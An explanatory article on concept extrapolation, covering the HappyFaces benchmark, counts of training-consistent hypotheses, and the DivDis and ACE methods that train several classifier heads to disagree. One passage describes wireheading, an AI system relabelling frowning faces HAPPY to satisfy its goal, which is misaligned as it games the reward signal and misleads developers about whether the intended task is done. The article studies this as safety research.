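# Can a few hypotheses cover every way a concept could extend? The number of training-consistent hypotheses as a limit on concept extrapolation

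## What is concept extrapolation, and why does it keep several hypotheses?

Concept extrapolation is the task of extending a concept or goal defined by limited examples to situations those examples do not settle. The term comes from AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm. *Concept Extrapolation*, a short primer (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), illustrates the need for it with the word "death". People once defined death as the stopping of the heart, which was easy to check and coincided with permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Medical advances then made it possible for a patient whose heart had stopped to be up and about the next day, so a police AI using the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients.

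Methods for concept extrapolation usually train a model to keep several hypotheses about what its examples mean and choose among them later. But a few hypotheses may not include the right one, because the examples are typically consistent with an enormous number.

### The faces example

Aligned AI, an Oxford company that works on concept extrapolation, illustrated the difficulty with a small image dataset called HappyFaces, published in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. The training set contains photographs of smiling people with the word HAPPY across them and unsmiling people with the word SAD. A classifier learns to label the first kind "happy" and the second "sad", and is then given an unsmiling face with HAPPY across it. The right label is "sad" if its developers wanted to detect emotions and "happy" if they wanted to read the text, and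 the training set is equally consistent with both goals.

A *hypothesis* here is a rule that gives every possible input a label. "Go by the expression" and "go by the caption" are two hypotheses, and both are *training-consistent*, meaning that they correctly label the training examples. These labelled examples are the *source data*. The *target data* are the unlabelled images from the new situation, which in HappyFaces include all four combinations of expression and caption.

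A *complete spurious correlation* occurs when an unintended feature matches the label on every source example. Which feature is spurious depends on what the developers intended. It is the caption if they wanted an emotion detector, and the expression if they wanted a text reader. Most work on spurious correlations deals with a milder case, in which a few labelled images break the pattern and training can give them extra weight, but a complete correlation leaves no such images.

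*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) formally defines concept extrapolation as producing a classifier that reproduces a desired human concept on the target data, given only labelled source data and unlabelled target data. The classifier's error is the share of target inputs it labels differently from the concept. Under a complete correlation, nothing in the two datasets identifies the desired concept, so Daniels and colleagues first try the easier task of producing a set of classifiers, one for each concept that fits the source labels. They can later use a few target labels to pick the right one.

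### Where the idea came from

Stuart Armstrong, formerly a senior researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and later at Aligned AI, came to the problem in 2020 through what he called "model splintering". A model splinters when the features or concepts that a goal is built on break down. In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, on AXRP, he gave examples from physics. Energy and inertial mass made sense in a Newtonian universe and had to be reworked after relativity, but the old and new concepts are recognisably continuous. Temperature can be extended into at least two concepts, a physical quantity (the derivative of energy with respect to entropy) and the felt sensation of hot and cold. Armstrong places all such cases on one continuum, with a car in a new colour at the easy end.

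The faces began as his toy model of wireheading, in which an AI system manipulates its own reward signal instead of achieving what the signal was supposed to measure. If the system becomes able to change the text on the images it produces, it can satisfy a goal that depends on the caption by putting HAPPY on frowning faces.

Machine-learning researchers have found much the same difficulty in ordinary engineering. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can return many distinct predictors with equally strong test performance. They found examples in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, health records and genomics, and showed that predictors which look equivalent on test data can behave very differently in deployment. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022),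 in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, motivate their method with a chest X-ray example that has the same structure as the faces. Many X-rays of patients with pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain, and then do badly on untreated patients, for whom a diagnosis would be most useful.

Splintering includes changes in how people or machines describe the world, such as the move from Newton to Einstein, whereas work on underspecification mostly concerns which rule connects a fixed set of inputs to a fixed set of possible labels. The training methods and nearly all the experiments belong to this narrower setting.

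### Why ordinary training returns one answer

Ordinary training adjusts a network until its error on the labelled examples is low, so it produces only one hypothesis. Which of the consistent hypotheses it produces depends on the method's *inductive bias*, its tendency to prefer some hypotheses over others. In its benchmark post, Aligned AI expects a typical network to classify by the caption in the faces task, because the text is more prominent than the expression.

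This expectation has good experimental support. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks on images that each joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. The first class paired a zero with a car and the second paired a one with a truck, so either half was enough to determine the label. After training, they shuffled one half at a time across the test images. Shuffling the digits reduced performance to chance, while shuffling the photographs made essentially no difference, so the networks were using the digits and ignoring the vehicles. Combining several independently trained networks into a standard *ensemble* did not help because, as Lee and colleagues explain, every member has the same preference for simple rules.

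There is some dispute about how absolute this preference is. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the same digit-and-vehicle task, analyses the networks by their strongest spectral components, and finds that they do respond to the photographs. If so, a network may carry information about a feature that its final output does not use, which would help methods that try to extract a second hypothesis from the same network. By contrast, *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes recent work in which Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are so strongly biased towards simple rules that researchers can construct datasets on which the models fail to learn from noisy examples.

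One might hope that more data would correct a bad choice. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain when it does. They model a learner as choosing the rule p with the lowest total cost in bits:

cost(p) = L(p) + N × D(p)

Here L(p) is the length of the rule's description, which Marty and colleagues estimate for a neural network from how quickly it learns the rule. N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits needed per label because p predicts the labels less well than the true distribution does. A shortcut has a small L, but if it sometimes fails, its D is above zero and the second term grows with N. With enough examples, a more complex but more accurate rule therefore gives a shorter total description. They tested this on handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks that also predicted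 the label. The predicted and observed training-set sizes at which networks switched from one feature to another had a correlation of 0.976.

In the faces example, the caption and the expression both predict every source label, so D is zero for both. Their totals under the formula therefore differ by L(expression) − L(caption), which does not depend on N. If the caption has the lower total after a thousand images, it will still have the lower total after a billion of the same kind.

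Testing on new source images is no better, since Lee and colleagues point out that any two hypotheses with near-zero source error must agree on almost all source data, including data held back from training. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes that validation on familiar data is not a reliable way to select a model for unfamiliar data. The simple rule can still be right, since a developer who wanted a text reader would get one, though only by luck.

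### Diversify, then disambiguate

If the source data are consistent with both the expression and the caption, it is reasonable to keep both hypotheses until other evidence rules one out. Lee and colleagues divide this work into two stages, which they call *diversify* and *disambiguate*.

These methods use one network with a shared body, which turns an image into features, and several *heads*, which are separate output layers that each represent one hypothesis. The diversify stage trains every head to label the source images correctly and to differ from the other heads on the target images. The loss functions vary between methods. Ideally, in the faces task, one head learns to follow the expression and another the caption. The target images need no labels, but some must show an expression that conflicts with the caption. The two rules agree on a smiling face marked HAPPY, so forcing the heads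 to disagree there would make one of them wrong.

The target data also make the search more manageable, because hypotheses can be compared by the labels they give to a fixed list of images, which is a finite problem, rather than over all possible images, which is an infinite-dimensional one. Two hypotheses that give every target image the same label count as the same for this purpose. For example, "the caption reads HAPPY" and "the caption has five letters" are different rules, but they don't need separate heads if the only captions are HAPPY and SAD.

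The disambiguate stage needs information that was in neither dataset. Lee and colleagues suggest three sources:

- A person can label the target images on which the heads disagree most.
- A person can label a random sample in advance, which is simpler but spends effort on images where the heads agree anyway.
- A person can look at heat maps that show which part of a source image each head depends on. In the faces task, one map would light up around the mouth and another over the lettering, and no target labels would be necessary.

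With two heads, a person's answer about a single frowning face marked HAPPY can be enough to show which classifier the developers wanted. That also settles every other image on which the heads disagree. Aligned AI's benchmark post distinguishes this from a system that notices an unfamiliar image and requests a label for it. The label such a system receives settles only that image.

The same post places the approach between two older ones, Bayesian learning and standard training. A Bayesian learner would assign probabilities to every hypothesis it could consider, including the emotion detector and the text reader, before it saw any ambiguous image. Standard training produces a single classifier and learns nothing from unlabelled images. The two-stage scheme generates alternatives only when unlabelled images make them relevant. This takes much less work than the Bayesian ideal, but it gives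 up the guarantee that the right hypothesis was on the list from the start.

### The coverage problem

Selection can only return a head that exists. The four rules below all fit the source data of the faces task perfectly.

| Image | Go by expression | Go by caption | Happy if either sign is present | Happy only if both are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, HAPPY (source) | happy | happy | happy | happy |
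| Frowning, SAD (source) | sad | sad | sad | sad |
| Frowning, HAPPY (target only) | sad | happy | happy | sad |
| Smiling, SAD (target only) | happy | sad | happy | sad |

Suppose the developers want the strict rule in the last column, and the network has two heads, one for the expression and one for the caption. A person labels a frowning face marked HAPPY as "sad". The developers then select the expression head, which wrongly labels every smiling face marked SAD as "happy". If the person had also labelled one of those faces, each head would have had one error. The developers would know that neither head had learned the strict rule, but they would have no better head to select.

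The general statement needs one more term. The *disagreement rate* of two hypotheses is the share of target examples on which they give different labels. Write h* for the intended hypothesis, h₁ to h_K for the K heads, and d for the disagreement rate. Then, whatever the method of selection,

error of the selected head on the target data ≥ the smallest of d(h₁, h*), …, d(h_K, h*).

If the four kinds of image are equally common, each of the two heads disagrees with the strict rule on a quarter of the target data, so choosing between them cannot bring the error below 25 per cent. Asking people more questions helps to find the best head but does not improve it. *Coverage* means that at least one head is close to the intended hypothesis on the target data, so the lowest error that selection can reach is near zero.

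Daniels and colleagues allow for a way around the limit: a further function could combine the heads instead of choosing one. The strict rule is such a combination, since it gives "happy" only when both heads do. But someone still has to find the right combination, and the heads must already contain its components.

Making heads disagree does not by itself produce coverage. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that heads may learn to differ using unrelated features, as long as they stay accurate on the source data. Suppose the source photographs all came from an old camera and the target photographs from a new one. One head could classify every photograph by its caption, while a second could do the same for the old camera but give the opposite answer for the new one. Both heads would fit the source data and disagree on every target image, but nobody would want the second head's rule.

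Armstrong said in the AXRP interview that counting only two models in the faces task reflects a human judgement about which features matter. A classifier could equally use visible teeth, the corners of the mouth or the first letter of the caption, and these classifiers would disagree on other images. A commenter on the benchmark post suggested that being ready for every possible split might take more than two classifiers. Lee and colleagues write that a learner's beliefs should ideally cover all the near-optimal hypotheses, but that this is very hard in practice because there are so many of them. Most of their experiments use two heads.

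Armstrong answers that far fewer extrapolations are useful than are possible. But the *consistent set*, all the training-consistent hypotheses that a given type of model can express, grows very rapidly as inputs become richer. The method works only if a few heads, drawn from that set without knowledge of the intended hypothesis, include one close to it.

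## How many hypotheses fit the same training data?

The simplest way to measure the consistent set is to count the possible labellings of the target examples, ignoring their content. If there are m target examples and q possible labels, and the model class can express every labelling, each example can take any label independently of the others, so there are q^m target labellings. With two labels, ten target images allow 1,024 labellings and a hundred allow about 1.3 × 10^30. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, use this count to argue that making hypotheses disagree is not enough by itself, because a method might need exponentially many of them to cover the possibilities. ("OOD" means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data.) One of their test datasets, Office-Home, has 65 categories of household and office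 objects, so ten images from it allow about 1.3 × 10^18 labellings.

The source data do not appear in the formula. Source labels constrain a hypothesis only on the source examples, so adding more source examples does not change the number of target labellings unless some of the new examples are also in the target set.

The assumption that the class can express every labelling matters. Classifiers that separate points in a plane with a straight line can give every combination of two labels to some sets of three points, but to no set of four. The size of the largest set that a class can label in every way is called its *VC dimension*, so theirs is three. Sauer's lemma uses the VC dimension to limit the number of labellings a class can produce. For a hundred points and a VC dimension of three, the limit is 166,751.

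But a class with few adjustable parts can also escape such a limit. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) describes one with a single adjustable angle. In effect, each hypothesis in the class multiplies a point's position on a line by a number between 0 and 1, rounds down, and labels the point 1 if the result is odd and 0 if it is even. For example, the number 0.625 labels points at 2, 4 and 8 as 1, 0 and 1, because the products 1.25, 2.5 and 5 round down to 1, 2 and 5. In binary, 0.625 is 0.101, and the digits after the point are the labels in order. A longer string of digits can encode any labelling of a longer list of points. Deep networks are also very flexible, and Benoit and colleagues cite earlier work in which such networks fitted even random labels.

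### Counting by features

Most of the q^m labellings are uninteresting. Some, for example, give one frowning face the label "happy" and an almost identical one the label "sad". The count is smaller if a rule can depend only on a few named features, so that two images with the same features always get the same label.

Take n binary features that always agree in the source data. Every positive example has all of them and every negative example has none. There are 2^n possible patterns of features, and the source data contain only two. A rule can give either label to each of the other 2^n − 2 patterns, so the number of rules that fit is

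2^(2^n − 2).

In the faces task, n is 2 and two patterns are missing from the source data. By the formula, only four rules based on these two features fit the data, and they are the four in the earlier table (expression, caption, both signs, or either sign).

If all the happy photographs also have a bright background and all the sad ones a dark background, there are three features, six missing patterns and 64 rules. Each further feature squares the number of rules and multiplies the result by four.

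| Features that agree in training | Possible patterns | Patterns missing from training | Rules that fit | Monotone rules that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 64 | 18 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 16,384 | 166 |
| 5 | 32 | 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 7,579 |

Many of these rules are unreasonable. For example, one of the 64 rules for three features calls a face happy if it has an odd number of the three signs. Under that rule, a frowning face marked HAPPY against a dark background is happy, but brightening the background makes it sad. The last column therefore counts only *monotone* rules, in which turning a feature on can change the label from sad to happy but not from happy to sad.

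The number of monotone rules for n features is called a Dedekind number. MathWorld's *Dedekind Number* lists 6, 20, 168 and 7,581 for two to five features. In each case, exactly two rules fail to fit the source data, the one that calls every face happy and the one that calls every face sad. Every other monotone rule fits, because a monotone rule that calls a face with no signs happy must call every face happy, and one that calls a face with all the signs sad must call every face sad. The column in the table gives the Dedekind numbers minus these two rules.

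The 18 monotone rules for three features are mostly ones that a developer could plausibly want:

- any one of the features alone (3 rules);
- both of a given pair, or either of a given pair (6);
- all three features, or at least one of the three (2);
- at least two of the three (1);
- one particular feature together with at least one of the others (3);
- one particular feature, or else both of the others (3).

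Monotonicity removes nearly all the rules at five features, but the number left still grows fast as features are added. There are 7,828,352 monotone rules for six features and about 2.9 × 10^41 for nine, which is as far as mathematicians have counted. Calculating the Dedekind number for nine features took 5,311 GPU-hours in 2023. Other restrictions remove many more rules, but they may also exclude the intended one.

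The number of hypotheses can be large even when features don't agree perfectly. *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, a chapter of Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning*, uses the example of predicting the days when a man called Aldo enjoys his favourite water sport. Six weather attributes, one with three values and the others with two, describe 96 kinds of day. That allows 2^96 concepts, or about 8 × 10^28, and 2^92 of them still fit the data after four days of different kinds have been labelled.

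Mitchell's chapter also explains why a vote among all the consistent rules can't settle a new case. If a kind of day is missing from the training data, then for every consistent rule that predicts enjoyment on that day, there is another that gives the opposite answer there and is otherwise identical. Both fit the training data, so the vote is always tied. Even an impossibly large network with a head for every rule would therefore have coverage but no information about which label is right, and it would depend entirely on the disambiguate stage.

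### Features that never vary in training

A feature that doesn't help predict the training labels can still increase the number of hypotheses that fit the training data. Aaronson and colleagues imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. In their example, x is 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and y is 0 if the pixel is red and 1 if it is yellow. The intended rule is x. The rule "x XOR y", where XOR (exclusive or) is 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1, gives the same answers when the pixel is red. When the pixel is yellow, the XOR rule labels every cat a dog and every dog a cat. They note that a neural network can represent the two rules almost equally easily.

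The same construction works for any feature that is constant in training. Each consistent rule that ignores the feature has a twin that gives the opposite answers when the feature changes, so the number of consistent rules at least doubles. In the earlier example, the head that reversed its answers for photographs from a new camera was such a twin.

Doubling is the minimum increase. Adding a pixel that is always red in the source data to the two-feature faces task gives eight patterns, of which the source data contain two, so the number of consistent rules rises from 4 to 64. The original rules and their twins account for only eight of these. Another of the 64 uses the expression when the pixel is red and the caption when it is yellow. If every target image has a yellow pixel, the source data no longer determine the label of even a smiling face marked HAPPY.

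Aaronson and colleagues present the pixel example as a modern version of a puzzle the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. In their wording, something is "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue thereafter. Every green emerald seen so far is as good evidence that emeralds are grue as that they are green. The date corresponds to the pixel, since all the observations fall on one side of it.

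Goodman argued that whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on the language. "Green" seems simpler to us because we need a date to define "grue". But if "bleen" means blue until 2030 and green thereafter, people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would need a date to define "green", which they would call grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter.

The *Limitations* section of an online AI textbook makes the same point with Boolean features. Given features x, y and z, we can define new features a = x XOR y XOR z, b = x XOR y, and c = y XOR z. The two sets carry the same information. The rule "an odd number of x, y and z are true" is complicated in the old features but is simply a in the new ones, while the old feature y becomes "an odd number of a, b and c are true". So the odd-number rule for faces, which looked perverse above, is a single feature if we choose the features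 differently. Which rules count as monotone also depends on that choice.

According to the textbook, this is not very troubling, because human language evolved to be useful and people usually represent data in ways that make simple rules work well. That is a reasonable defence of preferring green to grue, but it relies on experience with a vocabulary, and the number of consistent rules does not support it.

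### Dietterich's limit

These counts would matter less if an algorithm could usually pick the right rule anyway. In *Limitations on Inductive Learning*, Dietterich (1989) proved a limit on how many different concepts any single algorithm can reliably approximate well from a fixed number of training examples.

An algorithm learns a concept, in this sense, if its guess mislabels at most a share ε of all possible inputs, and if it achieves this for at least a share 1 − δ of the possible training sets. With n binary features there are 2^n inputs. After m examples, 2^(2^n − m) concepts are still consistent, and the algorithm must choose one guess. That guess is a good approximation only to those consistent concepts that differ from it on at most ε2^n of the unseen inputs. Their number is at most

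B = the sum of C(2^n − m, i) for i from 0 to ε2^n,

where C(a, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from a.

The rest of the proof is bookkeeping. Dietterich counts a "win" each time a guess is a good approximation to a concept consistent with the training set. There are C(2^n, m) ways to choose the training inputs and 2^m ways to label them, so no algorithm can have more than C(2^n, m) × 2^m × B wins in total. A concept must collect at least (1 − δ) × C(2^n, m) wins to count as learned. Dividing the total by this requirement gives

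number of learnable concepts ≤ 2^m × B / (1 − δ).

For example, with three features, four training examples, an allowance of one error in eight and success on 90 per cent of training sets, B is 1 + 4 = 5, and the limit is 88 of the 256 possible concepts, or about a third. With five features and sixteen training examples, which is again half of all the inputs, the same tolerances give a limit of about 183 million out of 4.3 billion, or about 4 per cent. Real training sets contain a far smaller fraction of the possible inputs.

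Dietterich also tried to learn every concept definable with three binary features using three algorithms of the time: a method that learns conjunctions, the decision-tree method ID3, and a small neural network. Each learned only a very small fraction of the concepts. ID3 failed on most of them even though decision trees can represent any Boolean concept, so a method that can express the right hypothesis won't necessarily find it.

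Modern networks are much better than the one in this experiment, but the theorem covers all algorithms, including ones that invent new features. It doesn't establish whether the concepts an algorithm does learn are the ones people care about. Dietterich thought that people must use much more than labelled examples, since they learn well in so many domains.

In one respect, the theorem makes concept extrapolation look easier than it is. It considers training sets drawn evenly from all possible inputs, whereas the source data in the faces task never include a conflicting image, however many photographs there are. On the other hand, the theorem allows only one hypothesis. If an algorithm could return K hypotheses and get credit for the best, each training set would produce at most K times as many wins, so the limit would rise by at most a factor of K (two for a model with two heads).

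### No free lunch

The same kind of counting leads to a broader result, the *no-free-lunch* theorems. David Wolpert, in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), showed that for any two algorithms A and B, loosely speaking, A has the lower expected error outside the training set on as many possible targets as B does. This is true even if A picks the method that does best on held-out data and B picks the one that does worst on the same data.

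In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) give the example of predicting whether a bowl of oats will be tasty from its temperature, colour and smell, each of which has two values. There are eight kinds of bowl, and the training data include labels for six. The other two can be labelled in four ways. Whatever an algorithm predicts for them, it gets both right under one labelling, one right under two labellings, and neither right under the fourth. Averaged over these four labellings, every algorithm's error on the unseen bowls is exactly one half.

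The key word is "average", which here means giving the four combinations equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that nothing justifies this weighting, and that using it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If every labelling is equally likely, the six known bowls carry no information about the labels of the unseen ones. *Limitations* likewise concludes that learning is possible because some functions are more likely than others.

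Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker conclusion, that no algorithm can succeed everywhere using data alone, so each one needs an inductive bias. They add that many standard methods take a class of models as an explicit second input, and that such a method can be justified relative to the chosen class. This seems right, and it means that the theorems allow a small set of heads to succeed, but that diversity among the heads can't replace a good bias.

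The theorems also apply to methods that learn only from the training data, whereas the disambiguate stage uses additional information. If all four rules in the faces task are equally likely, a single consistent hypothesis mislabels half of the two conflicting patterns on average, but the better of any two different hypotheses mislabels only a quarter. A second head would therefore help even if the world had no regularities to exploit. This benefit shrinks quickly as features are added. With three features, the better hypothesis in the best possible pair mislabels an average of 34 per cent of the missing patterns. With four, it mislabels 40 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

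### Rules, target labellings and concepts

"The number of consistent hypotheses" can refer to three different quantities, and an argument about one may not apply to the others.

The formula 2^(2^n − 2) counts rules, which label every possible input, and it treats two descriptions of the same rule as one. Even a simple language can have many more descriptions than rules. In the water-sport example from Mitchell's chapter, each hypothesis sets a condition on each of the six attributes. There are 5,120 such descriptions but only 973 distinct rules, because every description containing an impossible condition rejects every day.

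A target labelling covers only the target examples, so if the target photographs include just two of the six missing patterns in the three-feature task, the 64 rules produce only four labellings, each shared by sixteen rules. The two formulas differ in which examples they let a rule tell apart. A thousand target photographs have 2^1000 labellings if a model can treat each one separately, but no more than 64 if it can use only the three features. In both cases, the number of labellings is q raised to the number of kinds of target example that the rule can tell apart and whose labels the source data do not determine.

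Concepts are harder to count, because people decide which differences matter. The number of target labellings can be far larger than the number of concepts. Suppose a classifier labels a thousand faces by expression but gets up to ten wrong. More than 10^23 labellings fit this description, and most people would regard them all as the same concept with a few mistakes.

Hypotheses that assign the same labels can also differ in other ways. *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets* (2026) describes a search for alternative neural models of METABRIC, a breast-cancer dataset, which found three high-performing models that shared no important genes with ten ordinarily trained ones. A biologist would treat these as different explanations, even if they made the same predictions for a given group of patients.

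Armstrong's claim that far fewer extrapolations are useful than are possible is about concepts. The counts of rules and labellings cannot disprove this, because they would be just as large if only three of the rules meant anything to anyone. They do not support it either, and no formula gives the number of concepts directly.

Researchers can get closer to such a number by fixing a scientific vocabulary in advance. *HypoSpace* (2025), a benchmark for language models, uses problems for which a computer can list every valid hypothesis, such as all the causal graphs consistent with a set of observations. In a test on real genetic data, more than 100 hypotheses remained valid. That is tiny compared with the number of Boolean rules, but far more than two heads could represent separately. As the number of valid hypotheses grew, the language models often kept proposing valid ones, but increasingly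 drew them from a narrow part of the list.

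## How are several heads trained to disagree at once?

A method's *loss function*, the quantity that training reduces, largely determines which few of the consistent hypotheses the method finds. DivDis, by Lee and colleagues, and ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), by Daniels and colleagues, both train all their heads jointly. They differ mainly in how they score disagreement on the target data.

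### The DivDis loss

With K heads, h₁ to h_K, DivDis minimises

(sum over heads of S(hᵢ)) + λ₁ × (sum over pairs of I(hᵢ, hⱼ)) + λ₂ × (sum over heads of R(hᵢ)),

where the developers choose the weights λ₁ and λ₂.

S is the source loss. For each source example, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the head gives to the correct label, so it is near zero when that probability is near one.

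I is the *mutual information* between two heads on the target data, which measures how much one head's answer helps to predict the other's:

I(h₁, h₂) = sum over all labels a and b of P(a, b) × log₂ [P(a, b) / (P₁(a) × P₂(b))].

P(a, b) is the share of target examples to which the first head gives label a and the second gives label b. P₁(a) is the share to which the first head gives label a, and P₂(b) is the share to which the second gives label b. If the heads' answers are statistically independent, P(a, b) equals P₁(a) × P₂(b) for every pair of labels, and I is zero.

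R compares the proportions of labels a head gives the target data with the proportions the developers expect, which are usually those of the source data. Without this term, a head could reduce I to zero by calling every target image happy, since a constant answer carries no information about anything else. Lee and colleagues treat the term as optional. They tested it on Waterbirds-CC, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water or land, in which every source image shows a bird on its usual background. The term raised accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background from 77.5 to 82.4 per cent. On one of their datasets of celebrity faces, it made almost no difference. The expected proportions can also be quite wrong without much harm.

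The heads usually start out alike. In a simple two-dimensional task, the source loss fell at first while the mutual information rose, because both heads were learning the same rule. After about 100 training steps, the mutual information began to fall too, and the heads diverged.

This separation matters to the final result. On Waterbirds-CC, an ordinary network scored 7.0 per cent on the worst combination. Training two networks independently and using a few target labels to pick the better one raised the score to 36.0 per cent, while DivDis with two heads reached 82.4 per cent.

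### Why independence rather than plain disagreement?

Lee and colleagues rejected the simpler approach of rewarding heads for giving different answers, because a head can differ from another on every target example by giving the opposite answer while relying on the same features. The second head did this in the earlier camera example.

Mutual information rules out a head that always gives the opposite answer to another, because its answers can be predicted from the other head's as easily as if the two always agreed. The table below applies the formula to the faces task, assuming that the four combinations of expression and caption are equally common in the target data.

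| First head | Second head | Disagreement rate | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | Caption | 0% | 1 |
| Caption | Caption, reversed for the new camera | 100% | 1 |
| Caption | Happy only if both signs are present | 25% | 0.31 |
| Happy if either sign is present | Happy only if both are | 50% | 0.12 |
| Caption | Expression | 50% | 0 |

Of the six possible pairs among the four rules that fit the source data, only caption and expression are independent. That helps if the developers want one of those two rules, but not if they want the strict rule, which requires both signs. The loss is lower for a pair of heads without the strict rule than for any pair that includes it, and the label-proportion term adds a further penalty because only a quarter of the target images count as happy under the strict rule.

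Independence does not guarantee sensible rules either. Suppose again that one pixel is red in every source image and yellow in a random half of the target images. A rule that follows the caption but reverses its answer when the pixel is yellow is independent of the caption head. It also fits the source data and labels half the target images happy. DivDis therefore does not favor the expression head over this rule, except that one of them may be easier for a network to learn.

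Adding heads creates a similar difficulty because the loss compares them only in pairs. If expression, caption and background vary independently in the target data, three heads that each follow one feature have zero mutual information in every pair. But the background head could be replaced by one that calls a face happy when an odd number of the three features indicate happiness, and every pair would still have zero mutual information.

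### The ACE loss

ACE makes the heads disagree on only some of the target examples. The idea is that two heads that differ slightly after ordinary training may already differ meaningfully on a few images, and that further training can enlarge this difference.

Daniels and colleagues call each possible combination of answers in which at least two heads differ a *disagreement group*. Two heads have two such groups, "sad, happy" and "happy, sad". Training repeats three steps on each batch of target images:

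1. For every image and group, multiply the probabilities that the heads give to the group's labels. If the first head gives a frowning face marked HAPPY a 70 per cent chance of being sad, and the second gives it an 80 per cent chance of being happy, its score for "sad, happy" is 0.56.
2. For each group, select the images with the highest scores, up to a fixed quota.
3. Train the heads on the selected images as if the group's labels were correct, so that they disagree there more confidently.

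The loss puts no pressure on the other images, so the heads are free to agree on a smiling face marked HAPPY.

The quota comes from an assumed lower bound on the disagreement rate. If the developers assume that the concepts differ on at least half of the target data, the standard version selects 16 images for each group from a batch of 64. With a bound of 10 per cent, it selects three for each group. The bound starts at zero and rises gradually during training, so early guesses affect only a few images.

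Training on confident labels also tends to move the boundary between "happy" and "sad" into regions with few images. Daniels and colleagues assume that the boundaries of human concepts tend to fall in such regions too, which would make the heads more likely to learn separate concepts than mixtures of them. DivDis has no comparable pressure on where boundaries fall.

Equal quotas are a problem when one kind of conflict is much more common than the other. A second version of ACE therefore combines the groups and selects the highest-scoring pairs of image and group overall. Because this version requires only enough disagreement in total, it can also accept the strict rule alongside the expression rule. Heads that learn these two rules disagree only on smiling faces marked SAD, so the "sad, happy" group is empty and separate quotas would force the heads to mislabel some images.

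### How the cost grows with more heads

DivDis compares every pair of heads, so K heads need K(K − 1)/2 comparisons. ACE considers every combination of answers except the two in which all the heads agree, which leaves 2^K − 2 groups. If each head follows one binary feature, these groups are the patterns counted earlier as missing from the training data.

| Heads | Pairs (DivDis) | Disagreement groups (ACE) | Target images needed for one per group, with a bound of 50% |
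|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 5 | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,022 | 2,044 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,574 | 2,097,148 |

The growth for DivDis is manageable. Lee and colleagues report that a training step takes about twice as long as an ordinary one, mainly because the network must process a target batch as well as a source batch. Since the heads share nearly all of the network, comparing a few dozen pairs of heads adds little time.

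For larger sets, developers can compare only some of the pairs at each step. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, compared one random pair per batch, which allowed them to train sets of 50 models on ImageNet (about 1.3 million labelled photographs). With their largest batches, each of the 1,225 possible pairs would come up about 40 times during training. They trained the models to disagree on difficult training images instead of separate target data, but the same sampling would work for DivDis.

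Daniels and colleagues proposed no such remedy for the exponential growth in ACE's groups, and they used two heads in every experiment. With their batches of 64 target images and a bound of 50 per cent, the standard version would run out of images at six heads, because dividing 32 selected images among 62 groups would give each group a quota that rounds down to zero. Developers could set a different bound for each group, but ten heads would require 1,022 bounds.

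The combined version avoids the empty quotas, but as described it still scores every image against every group, which takes 65,408 scores per batch for ten heads. Scoring every group is probably unnecessary. Each score is a product of separate probabilities, so a program could generate an image's most likely combinations in order without listing the rest.

The harder problem is that the combined version counts an image if any two heads disagree on it. In the faces task, nine identical caption heads and one expression head would disagree on half of the target images. That satisfies a bound of 50 per cent, so the loss would not push the nine copies apart. With many heads, then, the standard version requires too many kinds of disagreement and the combined version requires too few.

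### The disagreement rate each loss assumes

A loss can also fail with only two heads if the intended concepts disagree too often or too rarely. Daniels and colleagues worked out when the correct pair of heads achieves the lowest possible loss. If it doesn't, better training can move the heads away from the correct pair. Even when the correct pair does have the lowest loss, training may not find it, because other pairs can tie with it. Under the ordinary training loss, for example, two copies of the caption head score just as well.

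For DivDis, the correct pair must be independent on the target data. If one concept labels a share p of the target images happy and the other a share q, this requires a disagreement rate of exactly

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

When half the images count as happy under each concept, two heads that each label half the images happy must disagree on 50 per cent of them to have zero mutual information. If the concepts actually disagree on only 10 per cent, the correct pair of heads has a mutual information of 0.53 bits. Heads that reduce this to zero, while still labelling half the images happy, have error rates that add up to at least 40 per cent.

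The required rate changes when the labels are unbalanced. Daniels and colleagues used a version of the celebrity dataset in which the two concepts are hair colour and gender, and nearly all the conflicting images are of one kind. These concepts are almost independent when they disagree on 75 per cent of the images.

ACE's condition is less strict. The correct pair reaches the lowest loss whenever each disagreement group is at least as common as its assumed bound. D-BAT, the sequential method from *Agree to Disagree* (2022), penalises any agreement on target examples and so requires a disagreement rate of 100 per cent.

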